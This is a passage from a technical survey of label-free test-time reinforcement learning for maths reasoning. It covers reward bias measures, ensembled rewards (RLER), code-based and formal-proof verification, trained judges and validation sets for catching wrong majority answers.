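Self-judging left the model much worse than it started. Rewarding each answer by its vote share also did worse than majority voting, even though it keeps more information. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a likely reason. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question, such as frequent answers, confident answers or those that a trained reward model prefers, gave updates that fell measurably short of the gold direction. A judge with a fixed bias makes the same mistake on every question, so its errors add up across the batch.

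To find out which reward errors do most harm, Tan and colleagues defined three measures of bias.

- The noise rate is the average difference between the reward that a solution gets and the gold reward, ignoring the sign. In the example with votes of 9, 5 and 2, it is 14/16, or 0.875.
- The self-feedback bias rate is 1 minus the average difference between the reward that a solution gets and the reward that its own model's vote would have given it. Plain majority voting scores 1, the maximum, on every question.
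- The symmetry bias rate shows whether rewards for wrong solutions outnumber missing rewards for correct ones by more than chance would explain. Negative values indicate too many rewards for wrong solutions.

The third measure, the symmetry bias rate, is easiest to understand over several questions. Suppose all samples are correct on seven questions, and on each of three others the votes split 9, 5 and 2, with 9 for a wrong answer and 5 for the correct one. About 79% of all solutions are correct, so random reward errors would produce 3.85 missed rewards for every undeserved one. Majority voting instead produces 15 missed and 27 undeserved rewards, a ratio of 0.56. The symmetry bias rate is the difference between the two ratios, 0.56 − 3.85, or −3.3. On a single question with a wrong majority, the rate can never be negative under plain voting, so it shows the tilt towards undeserved rewards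 only when rewards are added up over a set of questions.

Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems, corrupting the gold reward to vary one measure at a time. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. They explain that missing rewards weaken the push towards correct answers, while undeserved rewards reinforce incorrect ones. Tying the reward more closely to the model's own vote helped when the majority was correct and hurt when it was wrong.

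These results support rules that withhold the reward when in doubt, since they replace undeserved rewards with missing ones. The evidence comes from one small model on artificial arithmetic, so it does not establish how large the difference is on real questions. SCRL's loss on Minerva shows that withholding too many rewards can also hurt performance.

The two-model method in the table, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), has each model write 8 solutions and pools the votes. When the pooled majority is large and the models are confident in it, the reward is close to a plain majority vote. Otherwise it is closer to each answer's vote share. RLER also trains on fewer solutions from an uncertain majority. The two models train on different questions, which keeps their answers more varied, and RLER merges their parameters into one model at the end.

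RLER beat majority voting by 4.5 points on average and came within 1.4 points of the gold reward. On AIME 2025, however, it scored 12.1%, below majority voting's 13.8%. Training two models takes more memory, but the total number of samples was the same, and the merged model needs no more resources to run than a single model.

A second model corrects a wrong majority only if it makes different mistakes. The merging technique that RLER uses is designed for models with a common starting point, and such models begin with the same systematic errors. Tan and colleagues' measurements show that a second model can do little in the hardest cases. When the pooled majority was wrong, it had 9.9 of 16 votes on average, and the correct answer had only about half a vote. When the majority was right, it had 12.1 votes. RLER's selection reduced the share of wrong rewards from 65.5% to 50.5%, but it trained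 on almost as many solutions when the majority was wrong as when it was right (11.3 against 12.0).

A wrong majority with the average 9.9 of 16 votes has a share of 62%, well above SCRL's minimum of 37.5%. And if the correct answer averages half a vote, then on many questions no sample contains it, and even a perfect rule for choosing among the samples could not reward it.

Other ways to get more information from the model have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with two of them. One trains a solution writer and a verifier together, and it beat plain voting on all three models tested, by 3.5, 1.0 and 0.4 points on average. The other weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps. Compared with plain voting, it gained 5.5 points with Llama, lost 0.3 with Qwen2.5-7B and gained 1.9 with Qwen3-4B.

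### Checking answers with a program

Running code can provide evidence that does not depend on how many samples agree. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a language model to check each sampled solution. The model writes a short Python program that carries out the calculations, runs it, and compares the output with the solution's final answer. A solution that passes counts as five votes, and any other solution counts as one. Solutions that match the answer with the most votes are then rewarded, as in ordinary majority voting.

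The method did better than plain majority-vote training for all five models on all three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8%. To test whether the gain came from another model's mathematical ability, the researchers replaced the external verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, with the model in training. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

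| Model | Plain majority vote | Model checks itself with code | Coding model checks with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The coding model could solve only 1.7% of AIME 2024 problems itself, so it helped by checking calculations it could not have planned. Two of the three models did almost as well when they checked their own work. Checking without running any code raised the maths model's accuracy to 18.3%, and running code accounted for the rest of the gain.

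The verifier judged 73% to 75% of solutions correctly. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions it passed were correct, depending on the model, and it passed 41% to 59% of the correct ones. These figures imply that only about 14% to 21% of all the solutions were correct, so rejecting every solution would have been more accurate. Still, a solution that passed was almost twice as likely to be correct as an average solution.

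This is why the method gives extra votes to solutions that pass instead of discarding every solution that fails. Discarding them was less reliable in the experiments because it also removed many correct solutions. But a limited extra weight can't overturn every wrong majority. With a perfect verifier, the correct answer to the competition problem would win with 4 × 5 = 20 votes against 10, while the correct answer to the misconception question would lose with 6 × 5 = 30 votes against 55. A weight of 10 would be enough to reverse the second result, but with the real verifier, a higher weight would also give more influence to the wrong solutions that pass.

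The verifier changed the majority answer on about 5% of AIME 2024 questions, compared with 11% on AMC and 13% on MATH-500. Both that 5% and the maths model's 5-point gain amount to between one and two of the 30 AIME questions. The verifier probably left most wrong majorities on AIME in place.

A program also tests only what the verifier writes. For the model that counts 1 as a prime number, a verifier that uses a standard test for primes finds 8 primes below 20 and rejects the majority answer of 9. But if the verifier copies the solution's list of primes into the program, it counts 9 and accepts the wrong answer. A verifier that follows the solution's reasoning can repeat a misreading of the question or a false definition, so code catches these errors less reliably than arithmetic slips.

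With 64 samples per question, voting with the extra checking used 61% more tokens and 26% more time than plain voting. With 16 samples, it used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64 and still scored higher on AIME 2024 (20.0% against 15.8%). Running each program took about 49 milliseconds. The main risk is a weak verifier. When a 0.5-billion-parameter coding model did the checking, the labels were less stable than under plain majority voting.

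The knights-and-knaves test described earlier used a logic solver instead of Python. The verifier translated each solution into formal constraints for the solver to check. These puzzles are a favourable case because their precise rules translate directly into constraints.

### Formal proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean goes further than running a calculation. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Even if all 64 samples give the same wrong answer, no valid proof of that answer exists, as long as the formal statement matches the question.

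A language model usually has to turn an ordinary question into a formal statement before it can prove an answer, and if it mistranslates the question, it may prove something true but irrelevant. Failing to find a proof is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because the proof may be too hard. A training method therefore still needs a rule for unproved answers. If it falls back on the majority vote, it reinforces shared errors on the questions it could not check. If it gives no reward, the model learns mainly from questions whose answers are easy to prove.

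### Trained judges and small labelled sets

Human labels can supply outside evidence indirectly, by training a judge. Shen and colleagues' judge, described earlier, accepted far fewer wrong answers after training on questions with known answers, which were separate from those the main model trains on. The judge's reliability on new subjects depends on how closely they resemble the labelled ones. A judge that shares a false belief with the model will tend to approve the same wrong answer however many samples contain it, and consistent mistakes by the judge can push the model in one direction.

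To decide when to stop training, Shafayat and colleagues also suggest regularly testing the model on a small validation set with known answers and keeping the most accurate version. On DAPO, stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse and kept roughly 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the gold reward. The researchers also saw two warning signs that need no labels. When accuracy began to fall, the majority-vote reward rose suddenly and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from those of the starting model. These signs reveal a collapse across many questions, but the model can settle on a wrong answer to a single question without producing either.

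A validation set has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3.5 points. A set that size can detect the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but not a single misconception that affects 1% of the questions.

To catch wrong majorities, labels would be more useful on answers with nearly unanimous votes, where no vote-based method can detect errors. If someone checks 60 such answers at random and finds no errors, probably fewer than 5% of the rest are wrong. If several of the 60 are wrong for the same reason, a person can write labelled questions on that subject and add them to the training set. Gilhuber and colleagues did something similar with images, and labels helped most in the regions that the model otherwise filled with its own guesses.

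No program, solver or proof can settle some questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Training can check the answer against a medical reference or with someone who knows, but both take more resources per question than running Python for 49 milliseconds.
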